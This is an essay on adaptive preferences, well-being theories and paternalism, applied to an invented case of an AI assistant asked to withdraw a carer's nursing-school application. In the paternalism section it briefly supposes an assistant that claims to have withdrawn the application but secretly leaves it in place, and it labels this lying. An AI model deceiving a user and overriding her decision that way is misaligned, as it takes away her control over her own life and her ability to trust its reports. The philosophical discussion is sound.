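# Adaptive preferences, idealized interests and whether an AI can know a person's true good

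## When what people ask for and what is good for them seem to differ

A person's good, which philosophers also call well-being, is what makes a life go well for the person living it. It is distinct from what is morally right. Roger Crisp's *Well-Being*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a donation to charity, which may be morally good and good for those who receive it, while it remains an open question whether it is good for the giver. What people ask for is usually a fair guide to their good, since they know their own lives and care how those lives turn out. But some circumstances distort what people want. A person with few options may stop wanting what she cannot have. Philosophers call a preference that someone has because her options are limited an adaptive preference, and they disagree about how much weight such preferences deserve. The designers of AI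 systems now face the same disagreement on a large scale. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using standalone AI systems each month.

In an invented case, Ana has spent nine years looking after her father, who had a stroke. This spring his care began to leave her weekdays free, and she applied to nursing school. One evening in August she tells her AI assistant to withdraw the application, because she "was never the studying type". The assistant has years of her messages. Many ask about her father's medicines, and her questions soon go well beyond his case. She once caught a dosage error that the pharmacist had missed. She described the weeks she spent on the application as her best in a long time. Three years ago she wrote that her brother, who would have to share the caring if she studied, had laughed at the idea and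 told her that she was never the studying type.

The messages cast doubt on Ana's stated reason for withdrawing, but they do not prove that she would be better off as a nurse. Researchers have already built a system, presented in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), that draws similar inferences about people's motivations from their unstructured interactions. The paper lists paternalism among the risks, noting that AI outputs often have an authoritative tone that hides the subjective judgments behind them.

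### Four ways a wish can mislead

Ana's wish may have adapted to her situation. For nine years she could not study, and she may have stopped wanting to. The philosopher Jon Elster's standard example of this is the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had a life of misfortune may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than people who grew up with more. Gabriel adds that they may want less because they mistakenly believe that this is all they are entitled to hope for. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the person being wrong about any particular fact.

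Or Ana may lack information. Perhaps she does not know that the school takes many students in their thirties, or that a first-year course covers the questions she asks about medicines. Someone could tell her these things in a minute, but other gaps are harder to fill. Crisp describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. When he is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either life. Reading about gardening would not help him much. Ana has never sat in a classroom as an adult, and her ignorance may be partly of this kind, in which case it overlaps with adaptation.

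Ana's brother may have manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including making a woman doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice. Philosophers disagree about what unites such tactics. Some say that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, some that it is a form of trickery, and others that it is a form of pressure. If the brother thought Ana could manage the course but told her otherwise to protect his weekends, he tricked her. If he sneered whenever she raised it, he pressured her. If he believed what he said, he may have done neither, although the effect on Ana could be the same. The assistant can't tell which happened from her messages alone. It is also not a neutral observer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI systems help shape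 what people attend to, value and come to want. An assistant that has talked with Ana about little except caring may have helped make caring her whole picture of herself.

Finally, Ana may be showing weakness of will, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes as acting freely and intentionally against one's own judgment of which option is best overall. She may still think that nursing school is the best thing for her and withdraw because the entrance test frightens her. *What in the world is weakness of will?* discusses a rival account by the philosopher Richard Holton, who holds that weakness of will is breaking a resolution, an intention formed in order to hold out against temptation. A smoker who admits that it would be better to stop, but has never resolved to, acts against her judgment without breaking a resolution. On Holton's account, it therefore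 matters whether Ana resolved to go through with the application or only thought it a good idea.

The diagnosis matters because it changes what would help. If Ana is frightened, it may be enough to remind her of what she thought in the spring, which appeals to her own judgment. If her brother talked her out of it, she needs to see where the phrase came from. If her wish has adapted, it is much less clear what would help, because the wish is sincere and may persist whatever facts she is shown. More than one of these may be true.

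### What she says and what she does

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. Ana says she wants to withdraw her application, but her months of work on it suggest otherwise, and it is tempting to trust what she did over what she said. Economists long did something similar. Crisp recounts that, because pleasure and pain are hard to measure, they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences that choices could reveal.

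Gabriel gives two practical reasons for caution. The first is that any stretch of behaviour is the best way to pursue many different goals, which the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell call degeneracy. Ana's reading about medicines fits both a wish to become a nurse and a wish to keep her father safe. The second is that choices give reliable information only about the options people actually have, so narrow options can distort what people do as easily as what they say. Until this year Ana never had the option of studying, so her long history of choosing to care for her father is little evidence of which she would rather do.

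### What Ana's good might consist in

In 1984 Derek Parfit divided theories of well-being into hedonistic, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes this division as now standard, then criticises it. Desire theories come in two importantly different forms, so there are four positions to apply to Ana's case.

Hedonists hold that a person's good is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured the value of a pleasure by its duration and intensity. A hedonist would want to know which life would feel better to Ana over the coming decades, including the dread of exams and the night shifts. Her opinion of herself matters only through its effect on how she feels. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Michael Plant describes a poor and miserable artist who judges that his life goes better than it would if he became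 an accountant. If accountancy would make him happier, the hedonist has to say that he is wrong. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing that they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Crisp thinks that philosophers now dismiss hedonism too quickly because of this one example.

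On an actual-desire theory, a person's good is getting what she actually wants. If only present desires count, Ana's good this evening is to have the application withdrawn. Crisp objects to that version with the case of an angry boy who wants to shoot himself to punish his mother for keeping him from a nightclub. Desire theorists therefore consider a whole life, but adding up every satisfied desire also gives the wrong result. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure, causes a fierce craving each morning and is always freely available. An addict would satisfy a strong desire every day, but hardly anyone thinks this would improve her life. A better version gives priority to what Parfit calls global desires, which are about one's life as a whole. A theorist of this kind would ask whether Ana, thinking about her whole life, wants to be a nurse. Plant argues that this is the only desire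 theory on which people really decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, and that it has the same implications as the view that well-being is satisfaction with one's life.

Informed-desire theorists hold that a person's good is what she would want, or want for herself, if she were suitably informed and rational. They would ask what Ana would choose if she knew what the course and the work were like and how well she would do. Cases like the monk who cannot imagine gardening make the theory attractive. John Rawls described a harder case for the theory, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her.

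According to objective-list theorists, some things, usually including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theorists would compare the goods in Ana's two possible lives. Nursing school offers knowledge and colleagues, while the years with her father contain a close relationship, which most lists would also count. Critics call these theories élitist because they imply that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. One reply is a hybrid theory, on which the items on the list benefit a person only when she enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy to the list, in which case making the decision for Ana would itself deprive her of something good.

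The theories often agree, as when someone would be happier as a nurse, would learn a great deal, and would want to be one if she knew more. But Ana may not be trying to secure her own good at all. Suppose she is withdrawing because her father would otherwise have to go into a home, and she says she was "never the studying type" to spare him the guilt. David Sobel's *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (1998) argues that what matters to a person and what is good for her can differ, and typically do. If a preference theory counts everything Ana cares about as part of her good, it makes self-sacrifice impossible, because whatever she gives up for her father benefits her. If it leaves out some of her concerns, it no longer covers everything that matters to her. An assistant that promoted only her well-being would then be working against her considered purpose, even though she had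 made no mistake for it to correct.

### Interfering for a person's own good

Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or acting against her will, for her own good. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, proposes three conditions: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it will improve her welfare or promote her interests, values or good. An assistant that showed Ana her old messages and asked whether she was sure would probably not be acting paternalistically by this test, because she could still insist. An assistant that told her it had withdrawn the application but left it in place would meet all three conditions, and it would also be lying.

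Soft paternalists accept interference only where the choice is not properly the person's own. The test in *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) is whether the person chose the act in a substantially voluntary way. In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak the language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go on if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even if he knows. In Ana's case, a soft paternalist might let the assistant delay acting on the request until it is clear that she understands she will lose her place, and would then have it do as she asks.

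Adaptive preferences fit this scheme badly. If Ana knows the facts and nobody is pressing her, her choice looks voluntary by the usual signs. But people dispute whether nine years of narrow options make it any less her own, and until they settle that, a soft paternalist cannot say whether the assistant may do more than check that she has understood. Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with her ends. If Ana still hopes to become a nurse, withdrawing defeats her own purpose, and what he calls a weak paternalist could object. If she has given up that hope, only a strong paternalist, who is willing to overrule people's ends, could object.

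### What an AI could be aligned to

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, brought many of these distinctions into research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. He listed six things an AI might be aligned with. The last column applies them to Ana.

| Target | What the AI does | What that might mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Withdraw the application |
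| Expressed intentions | What the person means by the instruction | Withdraw it, unless she was only letting off steam |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests she prefers | Weigh months of work on the application against one message |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if she were rational and informed | Estimate what she would want if she knew how the course would go |
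| Interests | What is objectively best for the person | Compare the two lives for health, education, relationships and the like |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Count her father's claims too, and her right to decide |

Gabriel finds a problem with each possible target for alignment. An AI that follows instructions literally may give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be irrational or misinformed. People's choices may harm them, express a wish to control how others live, or reflect preferences that have adapted to deprivation. To work from informed preferences, a designer has to correct the preferences people actually show, and even a fully informed person may want to harm herself or others. Gabriel is more favourable to using interests, since he thinks that disagreement about the core of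 human well-being is fairly narrow, and he treats not acting against human interests as a rough boundary on acceptable AI. But something can be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it. He favours principles that combine several of these targets, and he thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

Later work has mostly kept the list and moved further away from treating people's choices as the standard. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but should not be the target. Practice appears not to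 have caught up with this work. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says current methods rely heavily on short-term signals such as conversational ratings, and *Position* (2026) observes that for many assistants, respecting autonomy means following the prompt unless a safety rule applies.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, goes somewhat further. It asks the model to attend to users' immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, their right to decide matters within their own lives, and their long-term flourishing, all without being paternalistic. Its example of respecting autonomy is a programmer who wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with. The model may voice its concerns but should try to do it the programmer's way. In Ana's case, that suggests the assistant should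 mention the old messages and then, if she holds to her request, carry out the withdrawal. Laukkonen and colleagues would look at what she had agreed to beforehand. They distinguish consented guidance, where users authorise a system to help align their actions with their own higher-order goals, from technocratic imposition, where someone else sets or enforces those goals. If Ana had asked the assistant in the spring not to let her back out in a low moment, she would have chosen its hesitation in August.

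### Three separate questions

Whether the assistant should simply do as Ana says depends on what her good consists of, who could know it, and who may act on it. People often treat these as one question and assume that whoever knows best is entitled to decide.

Even if hedonism is true and Ana would be happier as a nurse, there may be no way for anyone to find this out. Ana has never tried nursing, and the assistant has only her messages, many of which she wrote when she was tired or worried. If the assistant can work it out, Ana may be unable to check the answer, and she would then need some reason to believe it. If she does believe it, she can still refuse, because she would rather be with her father or because she does not want software running her life. Crisp points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. A person could hold a highly élitist view of what is good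 for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference with their lives.

Deciding whether anyone may overrule Ana also doesn't settle what is good for her. Someone can have no view about her good and still be certain that nobody may overrule her. A hard paternalist, who thinks overruling her is sometimes permissible, would still have to show that the assistant is right about nursing school.

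## The case that adapted preferences are poor guides to a person's good

The modern debate about adaptive preferences grew out of the fable of the fox and the sour grapes, which Elster (1983) used in *Sour Grapes* to ask how far anyone should rely on wants that adjust to what a person can get. Utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that does most for people's well-being overall, and Elster was criticizing those who measure well-being by how far people get what they want.

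Elster sets out the argument in the title chapter, *Sour grapes*. A utilitarian would conclude that the fox loses nothing by being kept away from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he was already convinced that he would never get them, so his preference can hardly justify excluding him. In an earlier version of the chapter, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), Elster adds that this problem affects every variety of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules and whether it totals or averages welfare.

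Richard Holton, in the preface to a later edition of Elster's book, separates two complaints. One is that the theory gives no guidance, because if people's wants adapted without limit, they would end up satisfied with whatever policy anyone chose. The other is that satisfying an adapted want does not seem good enough. The fox in the fable would have done better with the grapes, however well he coped without them. Holton also thinks the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration, because the grapes are not sour and the fox has therefore made a mistake that somebody could correct. In a purer case, he would simply stop wanting grapes, without believing anything false about them.

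The complaint that adapted preferences are poor guides applies to individuals as well as to policies. A preference is useful evidence about a person's good if it would have been different had the facts been different. The fox would have thought badly of the grapes whether they were sweet or sour, because he couldn't reach them. If Ana came to think she was "never the studying type" in the same way, she would think it whether or not she had a gift for study, so her belief is weak evidence that nursing school would be bad for her. It is no evidence that nursing school would be good for her either, since an option that is out of reach can also be a bad one. Elster's argument is a reason to discount her wish, but it doesn't show what would be good for her.

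Ana also behaves differently from the fox. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) recounts a sequel in which the grapes come within reach and the fox jumps for them. Ana jumped at the chance in the spring, when her weekdays came free, but backed away in August. If she had merely adapted to having no choice, her reluctance should have weakened once she had one. Either an old habit of thought has outlived the conditions that produced it, or something else, such as fear of the entrance test, is holding her back.

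### Adapting and planning

Elster objects to only some adjustments to circumstances. He contrasts adaptation with character planning, in which a person recognises what she cannot have and deliberately reshapes her desires to fit. Holton mentions Stoic and Buddhist strategies as examples. Elster says that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people give up more than they need to, while a planner can match her wants exactly to what is possible. People who adapt also usually disparage what they cannot have, instead of learning to value what they can, as planners do. But Elster warns against expecting too much of planning, and thought his own earlier work had been too enthusiastic about it. For instance, people cannot become natural or spontaneous by trying to.

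Ana could have sent the same message in August whether she had planned or adapted. She was planning if she told herself in the first year that studying was out of the question and set out to find satisfaction in looking after her father well. She adapted if she drifted into thinking that study was for other people.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, accepts that the contrast matters but argues that Elster never defines it. Overshooting and disparaging things are typical signs of adaptation, but they don't define it. Colburn finds three possible definitions in Elster's text and rejects all of them.

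Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and describes planning as a conscious strategy. Taken literally, this implies that planning has no causes. But a decision to change one's character also has causes, unless planners escape physical determinism, and Elster doesn't argue that they do.

A more plausible distinction is that adaptation is unconscious and planning is conscious. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Elster describes a "blind psychic process" by which a person turns away from a desire because holding on to it is uncomfortable. Colburn replies that people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Hardly anyone sets out to become hungry or sleepy, and only a very strict notion of autonomy would make nearly every meal and every night's sleep a problem.

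Colburn gives most attention to Elster's remark that drives shape a person's preferences in adaptation, whereas higher-order preferences shape them in character planning. A higher-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. Harry Frankfurt proposed this hierarchical picture, and Gerald Dworkin built a theory of autonomy on it. In Dworkin's theory, autonomous people can examine their ordinary desires and accept them or try to change them in light of their higher-order ones. Colburn objects to reading Elster's distinction this way, using a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. If the wish for obedience wins and her reluctance fades, this counts as character planning on the hierarchical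 reading. Yet her wish for obedience may itself be sour grapes, a reaction to a society that offered independent women very little. The reading also fails in the opposite direction. Someone who is always hungry might deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food so that she can eat more of it, which is clearly character planning even though her hunger shapes the preference.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

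Colburn traces these failures to a missing account of autonomy. Elster treats autonomous desires as those that suspect mechanisms, such as adaptation, did not produce. That is circular if autonomy is supposed to explain what is wrong with adaptation. Colburn instead proposes that autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. The person must be disposed to judge her pursuits valuable if she reflected on them, but she need not actually reflect. A talented pianist who goes into cancer research without weighing the two careers may still have decided for herself. Her reflection must also be independent, meaning free of influences that cast doubt on whether she is the one deciding.

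Covert influence destroys independence. In Colburn's sense, an influence is covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as she is unaware of it. He borrows an example from Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. Viewers come to want ice cream and suppose that they want it for its own merits. If they were told about the adverts, some might still want it, but the explanation would be different, because they would either have found their own reasons or be left with a craving they disown. An influence is not covert just because a person hasn't noticed it, so on Colburn's account hunger and the need for sleep do not undermine independence.

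The fox fits this definition because he could not keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. A character planner knows about the constraint and adjusts her preferences because of it. Colburn would still call it planning if she asked an expert in hidden persuasion to change her tastes, because she made that decision knowingly.

In Ana's case, the question is whether she could keep her reason for withdrawing once she knew where it came from. Perhaps she wants to withdraw only because nine years without the chance to study led her to think less of it. Once she saw that, she could no longer sincerely say she was withdrawing because she was unsuited to studying. She would have to drop the wish or find another reason for it, perhaps that she would miss the afternoons with her father. Her original wish would then be the product of covert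 influence. But she might reply that she always knew she had put studying out of her mind because she couldn't have it, and that she now likes the life she built. Colburn would not object to her wish in that case, because its origin was never hidden from her.

With her brother, the result depends on what he was doing. If he lied about her abilities, the lie explains her belief only while she thinks it is true, so the influence is covert, as it was in the cinema. If he meant what he said, she can know that she got the idea from him and still believe it, as people do with much of what their families tell them. If he sneered until she stopped raising the subject, she may know why she gave up. Forgetting the conversation makes no difference, because remembering it would not by itself undo the explanation.

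Colburn's account therefore covers both the victim of a lie and a fox who has deceived himself, since both are influenced covertly. But it does not rule out open bullying, and a woman whose brother has sneered her into giving up has hardly decided for herself. Colburn leaves room for this objection, since he says that the absence of covert influence is necessary for independence and takes no position on whether it is sufficient. He also concedes that the account will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or do not think it important.

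Autonomy is also different from well-being. Even if Ana's wish is not her own in Colburn's sense, getting what she asks for might still be good for her. If the cinema had flashed pictures of broccoli, the audience's craving would have had just as covert a cause, but satisfying it would probably have done them good.

### Judging a preference by its content

Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster defines adaptation purely as a process, without reference to how well a person is objectively doing. Sen, by contrast, starts from the person's condition. Robeyns quotes his remark that someone who is ill-fed, unsheltered and ill can still rate high on happiness or desire-fulfilment after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". This makes adaptation a problem for hedonism as well as for desire theories, because the person Sen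 describes may be content as well as undemanding. Sen therefore prefers to assess people's lives by their capabilities, or what they are actually able to do and be.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed this approach using interviews with women in India. One, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no prospect of promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself, so she supported the children and did all the housework. By Nussbaum's account, Jayamma did not protest or even waste energy getting upset, because she knew this was how things were and would be. Nussbaum thought she seemed to lack a sense of herself as a person with rights that others could violate. Baber objects that Jayamma was simply being realistic and would have eagerly taken a better job.

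Jayamma's attitude may well pass Colburn's test. She knows that she expects little because little is available, and knowing this doesn't change her attitude. The same could be true of Vasanti, another woman in Nussbaum's work, who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. If their acquiescence is a bad guide to how others should treat them, the reason can't be that its origins are hidden, or simply that they adjusted to their circumstances. Nussbaum approves of some adjustments, such as when a child stops wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration. She thinks that telling the cases apart requires a theory of what treatment people have a right to expect.

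Nussbaum's theory is a list of central capabilities, including bodily health, political liberties and practical reason, which is the ability to form and examine a plan of life. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, quotes the rule Nussbaum derives from this list, that a habituated preference not to have something on it does not count in social decisions, while an equally habituated preference to have it does. If one woman supports girls' schooling and another opposes it, both entirely because of how their parents raised them, Nussbaum would set aside only the second woman's view.

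Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, admits that her capabilities approach goes against many preferences that women have about their own lives. Part of her defence is that governments should give people capabilities and let each person decide whether to use them. For example, someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast for religious reasons.

Robeyns argues that if a person turns down an opportunity she really has, a government that looks only at capabilities will attribute the refusal to free choice, even if it results from adaptation. Tania Burchardt found signs of this in the 1970 British Cohort Study. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation and experience of inequality strongly influenced whether they did. Their situation is fairly close to Ana's, but the finding does not show how the influence works. A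 teenager from a poor family may have adapted, or may have judged that more schooling would benefit someone like her less. David Clark reviewed the question for development studies in 2009 and thought that the available evidence gave only limited support to claims about adaptation.

### Khader and Terlazzo on respect

Nussbaum relies on examples and never says in general terms what makes a preference adaptive. The philosopher Serene Khader gives a definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). In the version that Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in conditions that do. Ann Cudd's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes another version, in which the last condition is that we believe persuasion,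 scrutiny of the preference and better conditions might lead the person to change it. Khader keeps her notion of flourishing vague on purpose, so that people from different cultures can accept it. Unlike Elster, she does not think that adaptive preferences have to be irrational or unconscious.

Khader criticises Nussbaum for portraying women as mere victims of backward cultures who lack agency. She argues that people with adaptive preferences fail only in some respects to want what is good for them, and that they often choose reasonably among bad options. One of her examples is a woman who risks HIV infection to avoid angering her husband. The woman has weighed the risk against losing her income and her physical safety, but an outsider might conclude that she does not value her health or will not stand up for herself. Outsiders also mistake making the best of a bad situation for getting what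 one wants, and unfamiliar ways of living for deprived ones. Khader therefore wants anyone who intervenes to work out with the people concerned what a flourishing life would be for them and what stands in its way.

Cudd finds the list of mistakes illuminating but rejects part of the reasoning. Khader argues that calling people non-autonomous leads to disrespectful or ineffective interventions, but Cudd replies that this cannot show that they are autonomous. She also questions calling a preference adaptive when the person is choosing rationally in bad conditions. If Jayamma carries bricks because the alternative is hunger, nothing is wrong with her preferences, and she needs better options.

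Rosa Terlazzo argues that accounts like Nussbaum's and Khader's still deny people part of the respect they deserve. She distinguishes primary recognition respect, letting people live by their own convictions, from secondary recognition respect, treating them as authorities on their own good. A state that adopted Nussbaum's list would show primary respect, because it would not force anyone to use the capabilities it provided. But if it endorsed the list as an account of what makes a life fully human, it would be telling citizens who reject an item that they are wrong about their own lives, and would divide citizens into those who can judge their own good and those who can't. Terlazzo allows that individuals may think one another mistaken, but she holds that states have no freedom of conscience and have obligations to all their citizens that individuals lack.

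Terlazzo thinks the problem is worse for people who have been deprived. Nussbaum holds that a capability requires more than external resources, since a woman with a shelf of books cannot read them until she has learned how. Terlazzo argues that for many items on the list, the internal part of the capability must include seeing the item as valuable. Someone raised to think only of her own interests is in a sense unable to care about other people, however many she meets. So a woman who came to reject an item while she was deprived of it lacks the capability until she learns to value the item. Her preference therefore counts as adaptive until she changes her mind, while a woman from a privileged background may hold the same view and count as an authority on it.

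Terlazzo extends her criticism to Khader only briefly, and part of it does not carry over. Khader's definition does not count a preference as adaptive if the woman would also have formed it in good conditions. But the objection about secondary respect still applies. She would have to convince an observer that she would have formed the preference in good conditions too, which nobody asks of a woman who grew up in them. The observer would also have already judged the preference inconsistent with her flourishing, and she might reject that judgement after long thought.

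Terlazzo suggests that adaptive preferences are those that people would be very unlikely to want to have if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's could then help identify conditions that tend to hinder such reflection, without implying that anyone who rejects an item is mistaken. This makes the person's own judgement decisive, but it is the judgement she would make in circumstances she may never have been in. Whether better information alone would change her judgement is a question for informed-desire theorists.

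### What an observer would need to know

Colburn's test concerns how a desire arose, while Nussbaum's and Khader's concern what is desired, so they can give different results for the same person. Jayamma knows why she expects so little, but what she puts up with is bad for her. Ana's wish to withdraw may have a suspect history, yet looking after a father she loves, with enough to live on, is consistent with basic flourishing. Khader would probably see nothing to correct unless Ana had lost her health, income or friends by caring for him.

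To test a desire by its history, an observer has to know what produced it and what would happen to it if the person found out, and both are hard to learn. Ana's assistant has years of her messages, which is more than most of her friends have. But she wrote them, so they will not give as a reason any influence that works only while she is unaware of it. If she says that she dislikes studying, she may be right, or she may be like the fox who sincerely believed the grapes were sour. An observer who is already convinced that she has adapted can explain away anything she says. Better evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether her reluctance fades after some months in which she really could study.

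A test by content requires none of this. An outsider can see that Jayamma's wages are unfair without knowing anything about her childhood. The outsider still needs a theory of the good that holds even for people who reject it, and philosophers do not agree on one. Khader avoids much of the disagreement by confining herself to the basics, but a standard modest enough for nearly everyone to accept gives little guidance on whether a woman with a decent life should train as a nurse. A fuller standard would give more guidance, but an AI company that built one into an assistant with millions of users would be open to something like Terlazzo's objection to the state.

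Khader's definition combines the two approaches, since it also considers the conditions in which the preference formed. This avoids some false alarms, because a preference has to fail on both counts, but the observer needs the facts as well as the theory. Even both may not settle the question, since Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Not wanting to study may have spared Ana years of frustration while her father needed her all day. Now that she has the chance to go, the same preference could keep her from a career she would have loved.

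## The case for taking adapted preferences at face value

If not wanting to study spared Ana years of frustration, adapting did her some good. Several philosophers think adapting often does people good, but they disagree about why critics are wrong to distrust adapted preferences. Donald Bruckner argues that many such preferences are rational. Baber doubts that most deprived people have adapted their preferences at all, and Dale Dorsey thinks it makes no difference whether they have.

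### Preferences a person would stand by

Bruckner assumes that an ordinary preference gives a person some reason to act on it, although other reasons may outweigh that one. Past choices and circumstances influence most of what people want, and nobody thinks that this discredits all of it. He therefore presumes that an adapted preference is rational too, unless something else is wrong with it. His test, which Breakey quotes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, is whether the person would endorse the preference if she examined it. She need not have examined it yet, and it doesn't matter how she came by it, as long as she could have "autonomously retained" it.

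Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. She acquired this preference through exploitation, but stopping her from playing would still harm her.

Bruckner's test is more lenient than Colburn's. If some of the cinema-goers learned about the flashed adverts and still wanted ice cream for reasons of their own, Bruckner could accept their original wish because they stand by it, even though a covert influence produced it. Similarly, if Ana reread her old messages, including the one about her brother, and still preferred to stay at home, her wish would pass the test however it began.

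It is hard to say what counts as reflection. People can think hard and still endorse irrational preferences, such as tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. But if reflection required full information about every alternative, hardly anyone could do it. Bruckner accepts that the idea needs more work. The test is also least reassuring in the cases that worry critics most. Friedman's obedient wife might examine her wish to obey her husband and endorse it wholeheartedly, because the upbringing that gave her the wish also gave her the standards by which she judges it.

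Breakey defends a narrower class of preferences. In what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, a person stops wanting something because wanting it was making her unhappy and she had little chance of getting it. She escapes disappointment and worry, and has more time for things she can achieve. Unlike Elster, Breakey doesn't think she needs to do this deliberately, and he includes people who simply tell themselves to get over a former lover. He contrasts this with the fox's unfounded belief about the grapes, and with resignation, where a person still wants the thing but has learned that nothing she does will help or that her happiness doesn't count.

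Breakey's defence does not cover Ana's statement that she was "never the studying type", because it expresses a belief about herself that may be false. The defence would cover her if she had said she stopped wanting to study because wanting it made her miserable. But that would be a reason to give up the wish while she couldn't study, and she can now.

### Wanting better and settling for less

Baber argues that critics confuse preferences with desires. They think of a desire as a felt craving, which people can lose. A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given the relevant information. A person can have a preference without feeling anything or even being aware of it. For example, someone who has never heard of Sanskrit may sign up for Spanish, although she would have chosen Sanskrit had she known about it.

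Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme came to raise their awareness. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum concludes that the programme challenged entrenched preferences, but Baber thinks it told the women what was possible. It is hard to believe that before the programme they would have said they disliked clean water.

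Baber interprets Vasanti's marriage in the same way. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings to a home with occasional beatings, and preferred either to destitution. She stayed with her husband because she reasonably expected that her family would not take her back. When they did, she left him. Her ranking of the options had stayed the same, but she had been wrong about which ones were open to her.

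This lets Baber explain why it is usually better to improve a person's circumstances than to help her put up with them. Her example is a dieter who has stopped craving bread and cheese. The dieter feels no frustration, but would still be better off if she could eat them without gaining weight, because she would choose them. If well-being were only a matter of avoiding unsatisfied cravings, losing the craving would be just as good as getting the cheese. Baber can therefore say that Jayamma is badly off without finding fault with her preferences.

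Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change, citing the Stockholm bank robbery of 1973, in which the hostages became attached to their captors and rejected official help. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, begged the prime minister to let her leave with the robbers. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages did not take a better option when one appeared. Ana's retreat in August makes her look more like the hostages, although Baber notes that people who have seen many schemes fail may hesitate even over an offer they want. Ana may still prefer nursing school but expect to fail there.

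Some of Baber's evidence fits the opposing view equally well. She cites surveys in which the share of Nigerian women who said a husband may beat his wife fell from 44 per cent in 2003 to 21 per cent in 2013. Baber suggests many women had been reporting the local rules, and later learned that other people lived by different ones. But the figure would also have fallen if the women's values had changed.

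Baber's defence also requires an observer to trust people's preferences more than their words, because she thinks that what a woman says, and even what she has chosen for years, may misrepresent what she prefers. Baber treats deprived women as competent reasoners, which Nussbaum's account arguably fails to do, but Baber still has to work out what they would choose if they knew more. An assistant that followed Baber could not simply assume that Ana's message states what she prefers.

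### Whether adaptation is ever what is wrong

Dorsey's conclusion, as *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) reports it, is that adaptive preferences are a red herring. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A preference is adaptive if the options that a person has, or thinks she has, shaped it.
2. Many such preferences are harmless, like no longer wanting to fly.
3. Being adaptive is therefore not enough to make a preference a poor guide to anything.
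4. When an adaptive preference is a poor guide, something else explains why. For instance, the person may not have formed it autonomously, or its object may be bad for her.
5. The same fault would matter just as much in a preference that had nothing to do with limited options.
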